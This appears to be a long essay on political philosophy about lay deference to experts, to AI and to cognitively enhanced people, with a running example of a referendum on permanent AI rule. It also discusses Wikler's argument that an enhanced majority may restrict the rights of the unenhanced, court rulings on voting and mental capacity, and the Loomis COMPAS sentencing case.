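Climate scientists have a record of this kind. By the 1980s they were predicting that the planet would warm, and it has. The record is less direct evidence about the cause of the warming, since the bus driver can see that a glacier has retreated but not why.

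### What one evening can establish

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) turns this sort of evidence into a procedure for a voter with a high-school education and web access. The voter asks whether the people making claims know the subject, are honest and answer their critics, and then whether those who pass these tests agree with one another. If they do not, she should suspend judgement.

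Anderson measures speakers' knowledge by ranking them on eight levels, from laypeople to the leaders of a field. A doctorate in an unrelated science carries little weight, and regularly publishing research on the subject carries much more. Signs of dishonesty include taking money from an interested party, cherry-picking data and falsely accusing opponents.

A voter can often tell whether someone answers critics just by following the conversation. Anderson imagines a man who denies evolution and says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats that no such fossils exist. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that he has not answered. If he had wrongly replied that two of the animals were reptiles, that would have been an answer, and the listener would have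 needed other evidence to judge it.

Anderson tried the procedure on global warming, relying mainly on Wikipedia and the pages it linked to. One survey of published papers found that 75 percent endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25 percent took no position and none rejected it. Among climatologists publishing on climate change, 97 percent agreed that human activity was a significant contributor. Thirty-two national science academies endorsed the theory. An opposing petition had 31,072 signatures, but only 1,400 signers claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* sampled thirty signers who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher and six people who said they would no longer sign.

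An evening would therefore be enough for the bus driver. Yet between 2006 and 2010, the share of Americans who thought that most scientists believed in global warming fell from 65 percent to 50 percent. Anderson partly blames the press. Nearly 60 percent of climate articles in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* suggested that the existence or causes of warming were uncertain, compared with 9 percent in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland. Americans were also talking less to people who disagreed with them.

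Anderson also describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs of supposed climate authors with strong academic credentials. Among people who favoured equality and community, 89 percent accepted the authors as trustworthy experts when they described global warming as a high risk, but only 51 percent did when they described it as a low risk. Among people who favoured hierarchy and individualism, the figures were 23 percent for high risk and 86 percent for low risk. Both groups judged expertise partly by whether they liked the answer, and voters would probably judge the enhanced woman the same way.

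Most people will never spend an evening working out which experts to trust, so journalists do much of that work for them. A Reuters Institute paper for journalists (2026) includes Anderson's criteria in its discussion of whom to trust.

### When judging experts takes expertise

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that even a willing voter could do what Goldman and Anderson ask. He thinks their criteria are right, but that applying them to a live dispute takes the expertise the voter lacks. A practised industry spokesman may beat an honest scientist in a debate. Sceptics can admit that most climate scientists agree but attribute the agreement to groupthink. The voter then has to judge how far scientists should rely on each other, which differs from field to field. When critics point to the sceptics' funding, sceptics reply that climate scientists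 depend on grants. Sceptics can also name distinguished supporters, such as Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and they dispute the temperature record.

Levy compares a layperson who settles such questions for herself to an expert on viruses who pronounces on the costs and benefits of lockdowns. In his view, the criteria only help people extend the trust they already have. A professorship, for example, will impress only someone who trusts universities.

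He is right that this evidence can do little for a person who distrusts every institution that might supply it. But the bus driver only needs evidence that would be more likely if the scientists were right than if they were wrong, even if it doesn't settle the dispute. The possibility of groupthink weakens the evidence from agreement, but that evidence would be worthless only if scientists in dozens of countries would have accepted a mistake as readily as the truth. Some checks also require very little trust. Anderson mentions that the report accompanying the petition imitated the layout of an article in the National Academy's journal, down to a fake volume number, which a person without a science degree can recognize as suspicious.

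When the experts in a field really are divided, Watson, like Anderson, advises laypeople to suspend judgement, and adds that they should not let a group of non-experts break the tie. A voter cannot always follow this advice, because the election may come before the experts agree. She can instead vote for the option that is easier to reverse, which would be "no" in the referendum on AI rule.

### Whether an expert's answer should replace one's own reasons

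If the bus driver settles on an expert, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinions, such as her impression that recent winters have been cold. Joseph Raz addressed a similar problem about commands. On his service conception of authority, which Viehoff adapts, an authority can bind people if obeying it helps them do what they already have reason to do. Its directives should be based on reasons that already apply to those people, and should then replace those reasons in their thinking. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator miss the point of arbitration if they keep weighing the merits after the ruling.

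The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that the verdict of a more reliable source should replace a person's own reasons for and against a claim, a view philosophers call preemption. The main argument for it is that deferring makes a person right more often. Suppose a scientist is right 90 percent of the time, a bus driver is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 42 percent of questions, and the scientist is right in six out of seven of those. If the bus driver always defers, she will be right 90 percent of the time. If she trusts her own judgment in a third of the disagreements, and chooses them no better than at random, she will be right only 80 percent of the time.

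However, the bus driver could always accept the scientist's answer and use her own opinion only to decide how confident to be. With the same numbers, the scientist is right 93 percent of the time when the two agree and 86 percent of the time when they disagree. Preemption discards this information, which would matter to someone who wanted to be 90 percent sure before doing something irreversible. Defenders of preemption can reply that the scientist already knows about cold winters, so the bus driver's opinion adds nothing new. That is usually true of climate science, but less obviously true of a decision about how people should live, because she knows things about her own life that no scientist has considered.

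In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether people should set aside their own reasons and defer to AI systems when the systems are more accurate than human experts. Lange argues that three familiar objections to this kind of deference, called preemption, become stronger with AI. First, any authority can overlook something that a layperson knows, and users who are impressed by an AI system's record may assume that it has taken everything into account. Second, people who set aside their own reasons can get stuck with a corrupt authority, and AI systems may shape what their users read as well as what they conclude. Third, people can often reconstruct roughly why a human expert reached a view, but an opaque AI system may offer only a verdict. A doctor who accepts such a system's diagnosis and stops thinking about the case has given up her own reasons without learning any from the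 system.

Lange proposes that an AI system's answer should count as one weighty reason alongside the user's own. The user should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider her trust in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- The system shows bias or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

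This is closer to preemption than Lange suggests, because a user who finds herself in none of these situations simply defers. But looking out for these situations keeps people in practice, whereas doctors who always defer may lose the skill to notice a mistake. The list also implies that voters in the referendum should not defer automatically to anyone, because nobody has validated any adviser, human or artificial, on whether AI should rule permanently.

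### Blind deference and political trust

Deference is blind when people cannot check or withdraw their trust. Lafont's slightly different test is whether people have reason to expect decisions that fit their own values. Lafont (2020) applies it to scientific advice in *A militant defence of democracy*. A bus driver can leave the physics to scientists as long as voters set the goals it is used for. In the Covid pandemic, doctors and economists could describe the hard choices, but Lafont thinks it was up to citizens to decide which economic risks were worth taking to save lives.

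Lafont argues against letting even a highly reliable adviser make the choices too. In her example, a trusted majority decides to allow gene editing of human embryos. Other citizens can obey the decision because it is probably correct, but she argues that they cannot make it their own. The majority may have thought that gene editing is harmless, that its benefits outweigh its risks, or that whatever produces the most welfare is right. Each reason would commit people to different conclusions about other things, so citizens who know only the decision cannot tell which of their beliefs they ought to change.

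Lafont's critics reply that all politics depends on trust. Members of parliament vote on most bills as their party's specialists advise, and few voters read the manifestos of the parties they support. The political theorists Robert Goodin and Jane Mansbridge, two critics Lafont answers, argue that deference can be more or less blind and that many cases in the middle are acceptable. Goodin imagines a citizen who accepts whatever the majority decides because she is convinced that majority voting tends to produce correct decisions. He thinks she is governing herself, because she used her own judgement in choosing the rule. Lafont grants that the citizen has used her judgement but denies that this is self-government, since a correct decision may still conflict with everything she cares about.

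Lafont's point about authorising a dictator is a reply to Mansbridge, who, on Lafont's reading, thinks deference is not blind as long as people can revoke it. For ordinary politics, the critics' argument seems stronger. Voters usually have only weak evidence that a representative shares their values, but this is tolerable because they can remove her. A succession decision would take away that option, so voters would need much stronger evidence of shared values before agreeing to it.

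### Deferring on moral questions

Whether humanity ought to hand control to AI is largely a moral question, unlike whether the planet is warming, which does not depend on anyone's values. Many philosophers think there is something wrong with deferring on moral questions, even to a reliable source.

Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who has begun to wonder about eating meat. Instead of thinking it through, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that it is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says Eleanor does not understand why. Someone who understands can explain the reasons, draw the conclusion from them and apply them to a new case, such as wearing leather shoes. Hills thinks people should aim for this understanding, partly because acting well includes acting for the right reasons.

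Sarah McGrath asks how anyone could identify a moral expert. People can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, without forecasting anything themselves. But they seem able to check a moral adviser's answers only against their own moral views. Viehoff raised a similar doubt about whether a whole community could agree on its experts, but McGrath's problem would arise for a person living alone.

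David Enoch defends moral deference by pointing to the people a mistake would harm. Suppose a man has supported three wars that his friend opposed, and each time he later came to agree with the friend. When his government proposes a fourth war, he would needlessly risk other people's lives by trusting his own judgement instead of deferring to his friend. This is a strong reply to Hills on voting. Her argument is more persuasive about how a person should live than about how she should vote, because a vote affects everyone else, and what happens to them matters more than the voter's own moral understanding.

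The example of the wars also partly answers McGrath, because the man can judge his friend by the views he came to hold later. One real case of this kind is Jeremy Bentham's defence of decriminalising sex between men, written in about 1785, whose conclusion most people in Britain now accept. If the enhanced woman kept reaching moral conclusions that ordinary people accepted decades later, for reasons they could state, they would have some grounds for trusting her next one. But they would have to be sure that she had not talked them into agreeing. The man also changed his mind after seeing what each war had done, whereas voters must decide on succession before they can see its effects.

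Voters could instead defer on the facts and keep the moral question for themselves. Watson describes a surgeon who is right that an operation would probably reduce a patient's chronic pain. The patient may still refuse because the recovery would keep him from seeing his grandchildren for six months. In the referendum, voters could rely on the enhanced woman to tell them what AI rule would be like and then decide whether they wanted it. This works only if she describes AI rule without judging it for them. If she tells them that people will "flourish" under it, she has already answered part of the moral question.

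### The five kinds of evidence in the referendum

If the bus driver had to vote on permanent AI rule instead of a carbon tax, she would have much less to go on. No one would have a track record of predicting how such rule turns out, and the enhanced woman's success in predicting wars and recessions would be evidence only of general ability. Climate scientists have a milder version of this problem, since they cannot repeat the Earth's warming as an experiment. Their forecasts can still be compared with new measurements every year, and governments can change policy in response.

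The bus driver would learn almost nothing from a debate between the enhanced woman and an ordinary opponent, because the enhanced woman could answer every objection whether she was right or wrong. A debate with an equally capable opponent would be more useful. The bus driver might then notice that an objection had gone unanswered, as the listener did in the argument about whales, if she could follow enough to recognise what would count as an answer.

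The enhanced woman's credentials would have to come from other enhanced people or from ordinary examiners. Ordinary examiners could certify her only on problems they know how to mark, and the problem of succession is beyond them.

Agreement among an enhanced expert's colleagues would be weak evidence that she is right if they all went through the same enhancement. Suppose a colleague would agree with her 99 percent of the time when she is right and 90 percent when she is wrong. The colleague's agreement then multiplies the odds that she is right by only 1.1. Agreement among people enhanced by different methods in rival laboratories, in countries that distrust each other, would be stronger evidence.

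Evidence about advisers' interests remains the most usable, because voters can often find out who would gain from a yes vote without following the argument. Much of this evidence will count against the advice, because the likely advisers have a stake in the answer. But interests can also make advice more convincing. Suppose people who would gain from AI rule would recommend it 95 percent of the time if it were a good idea and 60 percent of the time if it were a bad one. Their recommendation should raise an undecided voter's confidence only from 50 percent to 61 percent. If people who would lose by it would recommend it 70 percent of the time if it were good and 5 percent of the time if it were bad, their recommendation should raise her confidence to 93 percent. The most useful witnesses would therefore be enhanced people who expected to lose their own position under AI rule and supported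 it anyway. Even their support would leave the voter with a 7 percent chance of a permanent mistake, and she would have to be confident that they had no hidden stake and that they minded losing their position.

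## A society whose enhanced majority finds the rest incompetent

So far the enhanced have been a small group, and ordinary voters have had to decide how far to trust them. If most people became enhanced, they would also decide how far to trust ordinary voters. They might sincerely conclude that someone like the bus driver could no longer look after herself.

The philosopher Daniel Wikler argues that an enhanced majority would be entitled to restrict the rights of unenhanced people it finds incompetent. His argument appeared in the collection *Human Enhancement* (2009), and the economist Robin Hanson quotes its main passages in *Future Incompetence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias.

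### Wikler's argument

Wikler begins with people who have a mild intellectual disability. On some farms they manage well and do not think of themselves as slow. When they move to a city, where they must deal with leases, loans and timetables, they get into trouble, although their abilities have not changed. Competence therefore depends both on a person's abilities and on how demanding her surroundings are.

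The majority arranges society to suit itself, which determines how hard it is to cope, and people who cannot cope become incompetent. The majority then takes away some of their rights, to protect them from serious or irreversible harm and to protect others. A humane state leaves them as much freedom as it safely can. But Wikler says nobody supposes that people have a natural right to self-determination that rules out every arrangement in which the less talented do badly.

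An enhanced majority would also arrange society to suit itself. An ordinary mortgage might have ten thousand interlocking clauses, because most borrowers could understand them at a glance, and the bus driver might ruin herself by signing one. If today's majority may appoint a guardian for someone who cannot manage a simple lease, it seems that the enhanced may appoint one for the bus driver. Wikler concludes that they would be within their rights, assuming they meant well. He suspects that people object mainly because they would be the ones placed under guardianship.

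Intelligence tests give a rough idea of the change. Psychologists usually consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability when someone scores about 70 or below on a test with an average of 100, though they also look for difficulty in everyday life. If the enhanced scored 30 points higher on average than people do today and reset the average to 100 for themselves, today's average person would score 70 and would also have difficulty with everyday life in a society built for the enhanced.

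The weakest step is the claim that a majority may make society as hard as it likes. Suppose the enhanced rebuild the motorways for cars that people steer at 400 kilometres an hour. They would be right to keep the bus driver off those roads, but they could also have left her a slow one. Many countries already require employers and public bodies to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. How much the enhanced would owe her presumably depends on how much they would have to give up, and they would lose less by keeping a slow road than by giving up fast ones.

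Wikler's argument also works better for contracts than for votes. A single vote cannot ruin the person who casts it, so the only good reason to take it away is to protect other people. Suppose 600 enhanced voters are each right 80 percent of the time and 400 unenhanced voters guess. If their errors are independent, the right option will almost certainly win with or without the unenhanced voters. If all 400 back the wrong option, it wins by about 520 votes to 480. But a minority is most likely to vote together when its members share an interest, which is also when it most needs its votes.

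### Competence as a threshold

The philosopher Michael Gentzel replies to Wikler that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not let enhanced people do the same to people of normal ability. His argument requires a standard of competence that does not rise when other people become cleverer. Mill suggests one in *On Liberty*, which gives the right to run one's own life to adults who can improve themselves through conviction and persuasion, and people of normal ability can do this even when most others are enhanced.

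Wikler could answer that the standard made sense because people who met it could usually manage their affairs, and in his imagined society they cannot. A liberal who would protect one person from ruin needs a reason not to protect another who differs only in that she would have coped in an easier century. There is a reason if she can tell that a contract is beyond her and pay someone to read it, as people now pay lawyers, because she can choose and dismiss a lawyer but not a guardian.

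Moral status is how much one being counts morally compared with another. The philosopher Allen Buchanan defends a threshold for it, which Agar (2012) explains in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* as the capacity to reason about what to do and to hold others accountable. On this view, everyone who has this capacity has equal status, however well or badly they use it. Raising someone's intelligence would therefore produce an enhanced person, not a higher kind of being.

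Equal moral status does not guarantee equal political rights, since children have the same moral status as adults but cannot vote. According to Sparrow's *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (2014), Buchanan recognises this difficulty. Enhanced people could cooperate in ways that nobody can today, and they would have a legitimate interest in doing so. If the unenhanced would only get in the way, the enhanced would have reason to exclude them, and society could end up with two classes of citizen with different economic and perhaps political rights.

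Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, explicitly compares ordinary people in an enhanced society to adults with cognitive disabilities today. Most people think they have a right to set up democratic institutions that some adults with cognitive disabilities cannot understand. Beings capable of much more sophisticated coordination might have a similar right to replace those institutions with ones that ordinary people cannot understand. Douglas treats this as a possible harm of enhancement, because it would become permissible to exclude people whom it is now wrong to exclude. He does not think such harms obviously outweigh the benefits of enhancement, which could include faster science and lower prices for everyone.

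### Setting the threshold higher

The enhanced might agree that equality begins at a threshold but put the threshold above ordinary people. Douglas, whose terms Agar adopts, calls a threshold strong if no improvement beyond it affects moral status, and weak if moderate improvements do not but large ones could. Agar compares weak thresholds to a Spanish school with introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal in ability, but the differences do not matter until someone is good enough to move up. All of humanity might be in the intermediate class. The equality of existing people does not rule this out, because nobody has yet been good enough for the advanced class.

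Agar thinks that a higher class of moral status probably exists, but that ordinary people could not properly describe what it takes to belong to it. Anyone who understood the required reasoning would be able to do it, and so would already belong. He concludes that people should defer to sincere cognitively enhanced beings in disputes about moral status. He compares this to deferring to mathematicians that 0.999… equals 1, even though it still seems absurd to him.

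The comparison does not support him, because the bus driver can check that 0.999… equals 1. If x is 0.999…, then 10x is 9.999…, and subtracting x leaves 9x = 9, so x is 1. On Agar's account she could never check the case for a higher moral status, and the people making it would gain if she believed it. Their sincerity is not enough, since many slave-owners sincerely believed that they were superior. Philosophers also disagree about whether enhancement would raise or lower moral status. Jesse Gray argues that radically enhanced beings would rank below ordinary people.

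Under Estlund's qualified acceptability requirement, a claim to higher status could not justify political power if reasonable people can doubt the claim. Agar thinks people should avoid creating enhanced beings with higher status, because their needs would take precedence over everyone else's. He does not use their status to defend rule by the enhanced.

### Voting and mental capacity in law

Wikler assumes that a majority may now restrict the rights of people with intellectual disabilities, but courts and human-rights bodies disagree about whether it may take away their right to vote.

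A Hungarian court had placed Alajos Kiss, who had manic depression, under partial guardianship, and Hungary's constitution barred everyone under guardianship from voting. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that the ban violated his right to take part in free elections. The European Court accepted Hungary's aim of limiting the vote to citizens who can assess the consequences of their decisions, but objected that Hungary had excluded a whole class of people without considering each person's abilities. It also held that states need very weighty reasons to restrict the rights of a group that has suffered serious discrimination.

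This ruling would stop an enhanced majority from disenfranchising the unenhanced all at once, but the majority could still assess them one at a time and disenfranchise those it found incompetent. The court allowed something similar in *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021). A Spanish judge had taken the vote from a young woman with an intellectual disability after finding that she did not understand the consequences of voting and was easily influenced. Her mother challenged the decision, but the European Court ruled six to one that Spain had not violated her daughter's rights, mainly because the Spanish courts had assessed her individually. By then Spain had changed its law, restoring the vote in 2018 to about 100,000 people with disabilities.

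The Spanish judge's two findings would also describe many voters in the referendum on AI rule. These voters do not understand what a yes vote would lead to, and the enhanced woman can easily influence them. No court would examine them today, because courts examine only people they already suspect of lacking capacity. An enhanced majority might suspect everyone who was unenhanced. Individual hearings would then give the bus driver little protection, since a fair-minded enhanced judge could find that she and all her friends lacked capacity.

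The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) offers a stronger defence. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise that capacity. Article 29 guarantees their political rights, including voting procedures that are easy to understand and help from a person of the voter's choice.

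The committee that monitors the convention rejects capacity tests for voting altogether. In 2013, after a complaint from Zsolt Bujdosó and five other Hungarians, it held that taking away a person's vote because of an intellectual disability is discrimination, even after an individual assessment. In its first general comment (2014), the committee objected that states apply tests of mental capacity to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the tests depend on the assumption that the inner workings of the mind can be measured.

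If the committee is right, Wikler's reasoning cannot justify taking away the bus driver's vote. A majority has no such power over people with intellectual disabilities now, so an enhanced majority could not extend it to her. The convention might also apply to her directly, since it describes disability as the result of an impairment interacting with barriers in society, and an enhanced society would have many barriers. To claim its protection, however, she might have to argue that a normal human mind is an impairment.

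The committee's second objection would weaken if enhanced psychologists really could measure how well someone reasons. The first would still apply to any test that only the unenhanced had to take. But the committee's rule is easy for a state to follow now, because people under guardianship are a tiny part of the electorate. If the unenhanced were 40 percent of voters, the enhanced would have much more reason to abandon the rule.

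### Enhancing everyone

Another solution is to enhance everyone. Danaher's *On the Need for Epistemic Enhancement* (2013) argues for biomedical treatments that improve people's ability to acquire knowledge, including moral knowledge. Laura Klaming and Anton Vedder had suggested that magnetic stimulation of the brain might make eyewitnesses' memories more accurate. Danaher thinks that enhancing voters, judges and jurors could make a whole political system's decisions more legitimate.

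The argument is partly that voters who can process more information and resist emotional appeals should be right more often and depend less on one another's opinions. By Condorcet's theorem, even a small gain in each voter's accuracy could make a large majority much more reliable. The improvement would be smaller if everyone had the same treatment and acquired the same blind spots.

The other part concerns respect. Danaher holds that a state owes the people it coerces reasons they can understand, and borrows an example from the political theorist Dean Machin. A government bans private schools and makes parents use a nearby public one, basing the policy on long reports and costings that few parents can follow. Official summaries and an independent press would help, and Danaher adds that enhanced parents could understand more of the reports themselves. Without enhancement, parents may resist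 the policy or defer to the experts without understanding it.

Enhancement would also weaken the argument for epistocracy by reducing the gap between those who know more and those who know less. Danaher points to trials in which jurors must rely on scientific evidence they cannot assess. Enhanced judges might better exclude unreliable evidence, but enhancing only the judges could make the problem worse, because jurors and defendants would have one more group of experts to defer to.

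If enhancement made everyone as capable as the enhanced woman, voters in the referendum on AI rule could follow her month-long argument, look for errors in it, and vote on their own judgement. They might still disagree about whether the future it described was worth having, and Danaher does not say that enhancement would make reasons more acceptable as well as easier to understand.

The first difficulty is unequal access to enhancement. Legislators in Chile have debated laws to protect people's brains and mental lives, and *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation* connects equal access to cognitive enhancement with the fear of an elite that could control everyone else. Equal access at one moment may not be enough, because the treatments will keep improving. In *Enhancement and obsolescence*, Sparrow warns of an "enhanced rat race" and argues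 that it could be rational to prefer that some enhancements did not exist. How serious this problem is depends on how fast the technology improves and whether people can update the enhancements they already have, which someone whose parents edited her genes before birth may be unable to do.

Some people will also refuse enhancement. Danaher defines coercion as getting someone to do something she would not otherwise do by credibly threatening to make her worse off than she already is. On this definition, a company that sells a dying patient a cure is making an offer, and Danaher thinks enhancement is an offer too, because it gives people a way out of a disadvantage they already have. He also points out that states compel children to go to school, partly to make them better at acquiring knowledge.

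The comparison with the patient fails in Wikler's society. The bus driver can manage her life now, but she will lose that ability because other people have enhanced themselves and made everything harder. Nobody has threatened her, but she will be worse off than she is today unless she accepts a treatment she does not want. Douglas says competitive pressure of this kind might count as a soft form of coercion. The comparison with school is better, although a pupil can later reject what her teachers told her, whereas an adult may be unable to reject a change to the way she thinks.

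Critics of Klaming and Vedder worried that people would come to see themselves as cogs in a machine if a state enhanced their minds for the common good. Danaher replies that enhancement would help them take part in decisions and make their voices heard. His reply is convincing if the treatment only improves memory and reasoning, but less so if it also changes what people care about, because a government could then in effect choose the result of a referendum on succession by enhancing voters shortly beforehand.

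### The claim to extra political weight

Sparrow doubts that morally enhancing everyone would make people equal. Moral enhancement means changing people's dispositions so that they behave better, for instance by making them more altruistic. Even if everyone had the same treatment, some people would respond more than others. If the most moral people benefited most and the least moral did not benefit at all, the gap between them would grow. Scientists who could produce such changes could probably also measure them, and so identify the most moral people.

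Morally enhanced people would then have a claim to more than an equal share of political power. Sparrow finds the claim strongest on "elite" theories of democracy, in which voters only choose between competing groups of leaders. Such a system could restrict office to the morally enhanced and still let the public vote them out. If democracy is valuable because majorities tend to be right, people with better moral judgement should be right even more often. Even those who value democracy for its public debate might give extra weight to people who can tell good moral arguments from bad ones.

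Sparrow leaves open how far this applies to cognitive enhancement. The difference between moral and cognitive enhancement matters because the best reason to limit clever people's power is that they may favour themselves. Mill proposed capping the extra votes of the educated for this reason. People who were truly more moral would need the cap less, or not at all. Sparrow notes that the case for an enhanced elite would be most compelling if its members were enhanced both cognitively and morally.

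Sparrow argues that truly moral people would accept such power out of duty if their rule really would be better, as the philosopher-rulers do in Plato's *Republic*. He takes the possibility of unrest over unequal rights more seriously than the objection that moral people would refuse to rule, but he thinks nobody can yet say whether the unrest would outweigh the benefits.

Sparrow offers this conclusion as a reason for people who value political equality to be wary of moral enhancement. He doubts that the technology will ever work, and he also worries about what would happen if it failed without anyone noticing. Scientists tend to find what they have invested in finding, and people disagree so much about morality that it would be hard to prove that the supposedly enhanced were no better than anyone else. Authoritarian rulers already say that only they can be trusted with the nation's interests,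 and they could use a bogus science of moral enhancement to support that claim.

This applies with less force to intelligence, which is easier to test, at least on questions whose answers other people can eventually check.

### Whether a decent state would prevent two classes

In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a liberal democracy in which genetic enhancements are safe, affordable and voluntary, and the government may subsidise them. Most stories about an enhanced elite assume instead that only the rich can afford enhancement or that a tyrant controls it. In Bognar's democracy, the one serious problem is that many citizens distrust the government, companies and scientists, as many do in Western countries today.

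In such a country, people might refuse enhancement for the same sorts of reasons that many refused Covid-19 vaccines. The science is complicated, and large companies and government agencies would be heavily involved. Many people already believe that nature is safe and technology dangerous, or that changing human genes destroys human dignity. Politicians could exploit this distrust. Over several generations, families that accepted enhancement would become healthier, cleverer and richer, while the others would fall behind and might form a large underclass.

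Bognar finds it surprisingly hard to say that the state must stop this. The philosopher John Rawls required equal basic liberties, and the unenhanced could keep theirs. Rawls allowed economic inequalities that benefit the worst off, and the discoveries of the enhanced might benefit them. He also required people with similar talent and motivation to have similar chances, but that requirement is harder to apply when talent itself depends on whether someone accepted enhancement.

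Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for people to be worse off through no fault or choice of their own. Bognar concludes that on this view the state may owe the unenhanced no compensation, since they turned down an enhancement that was available to everyone. That seems wrong for their children. A woman whose parents refused to edit her genes before she was born did not choose her disadvantage, and by the second generation most of the underclass would be in her position.

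Other egalitarians care less about who has what than about whether citizens can relate to one another as equals, without domination. They have a clearer reason to object, but Bognar thinks they face a dilemma, which he does not resolve. If the state restricts enhancement, it sides with people who think editing human genes is wrong, and so abandons its neutrality between ideas of how to live. If it does nothing, a hierarchy may form. He also notes that the unenhanced could become the dominant group if politicians used their distrust of elites to win power.

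Bognar argues that people should not be treated as incompetent for refusing enhancement, because refusal is a voluntary choice, however irrational, and overriding it would soon lead to coercion. But this argument protects only the decision to refuse. In Wikler's argument, the enhanced could respect a person's refusal and still appoint a guardian for her thirty years later because she could no longer cope with the society they had built. This gives a reason to doubt Bognar's assumption that the enhanced and the unenhanced could keep equal political rights.

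Equal rights would not be enough to protect the unenhanced from a succession decision. If 60 percent of voters were enhanced and all of them voted yes, they would win without a single unenhanced vote. A state could require a majority within each group, much as Switzerland changes its constitution only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons agree. This would give the unenhanced a veto, and some would use it out of the distrust that Bognar describes. The state would also have to decide who belonged to which group. Bognar accepts that there may be no sharp line between them, because people would choose different combinations of enhancements. The enhanced would have the votes to decide where to draw the line.

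## Sentencing by a secret algorithm, and government by reasoning nobody can follow

Some people already go to prison partly because of calculations that neither they nor their judges can examine. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with his scores from COMPAS, a program the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections staff plan treatment and supervision.

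COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal record and an interview to estimate how often people with a similar history offend again. It rates the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

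Loomis appealed. He argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check his scores because Northpointe kept its formula as a trade secret. The two sides could not even agree on how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis believed being a man counted against him directly, while the state believed the program only compared men with other men.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected the appeal. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, pointed out that Loomis had received a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as the number of times police had arrested him (12). He could correct mistakes in the list and argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. But he could not see how much each answer had affected the scores.

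The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. A judge may consider them but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must include warnings to the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, not individuals, that some studies suggest they overstate the risk posed by minority defendants, that nobody has tested them on Wisconsin's population, and that Northpointe did not develop them for sentencing.

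Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the court then refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to the encyclopedia entry *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

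The ruling protects defendants only if the scores make no difference. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without them, and the court relied on this. If he was right, Loomis lost nothing, but there was also no point in showing the judge the scores. If a score does change another defendant's sentence, that defendant cannot challenge how the score was calculated. The warnings are little help, because a judge who reads that a score may be too high for black defendants still does not know how much to lower it.

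Accurate prediction did not require secrecy. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well as COMPAS, and a court could print that formula on one page.

### Danaher's argument against rule by algorithm

Danaher's article on government by algorithm appeared in the same year as the Loomis ruling and makes a more general case. He uses the word "algocracy" for a system in which computer programs organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within it. His argument, in simpler words, is:

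1. A legitimate decision procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far they can do either.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. A program puts each item wherever there is room, so a book may sit beside a saucepan, and workers rely on the program to find anything. They know that this saves space, but none of them could keep track of the shelves. Danaher fears that governments will drift into the same position, starting with programs that officials understand and gradually adding ones they don't. Companies protect their programs as trade secrets. Machine-learning systems derive their rules from data, and often nobody can say why they produced a particular result. New programs also run on top of old ones written by other people, so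 someone who understands one program may not understand what the whole system does.

Reuben Binns is less worried, noting in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that many systems use fairly simple methods, such as decision trees, and that there are promising ways to explain the results of complex ones. The COMPAS case supports his view, since Northpointe's secrecy was the main obstacle to understanding the software.

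Danaher looks for ways to keep the benefits of government algorithms without excluding citizens. A program can search financial records for tax evasion more thoroughly than an understaffed agency can, and it might be less biased than the officials it replaces.

### Whether it is enough to know what a system is for

Suppose a tax authority uses a program to choose whom to audit, and everyone knows that it picks out likely evaders. Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than this general rationale. The state is coercing people who are the moral equals of its officials, so citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors the program uses, though not every detail of how it works.

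Much of what democracies do now would fail this standard if it were applied strictly. Tax authorities kept some of their criteria for choosing audits secret long before they used machine learning, so that evaders could not work around them. A jury can send someone to prison for life without giving reasons. Danaher admits that citizens already depend on experts to explain public decisions and often to make them. He calls this a compromise between good results and fair procedure, and thinks people should overcome it if they can. But if existing democracies are legitimate despite this compromise, then citizens' lack of understanding reduces a government's legitimacy without eliminating it, and better results might be worth some loss.

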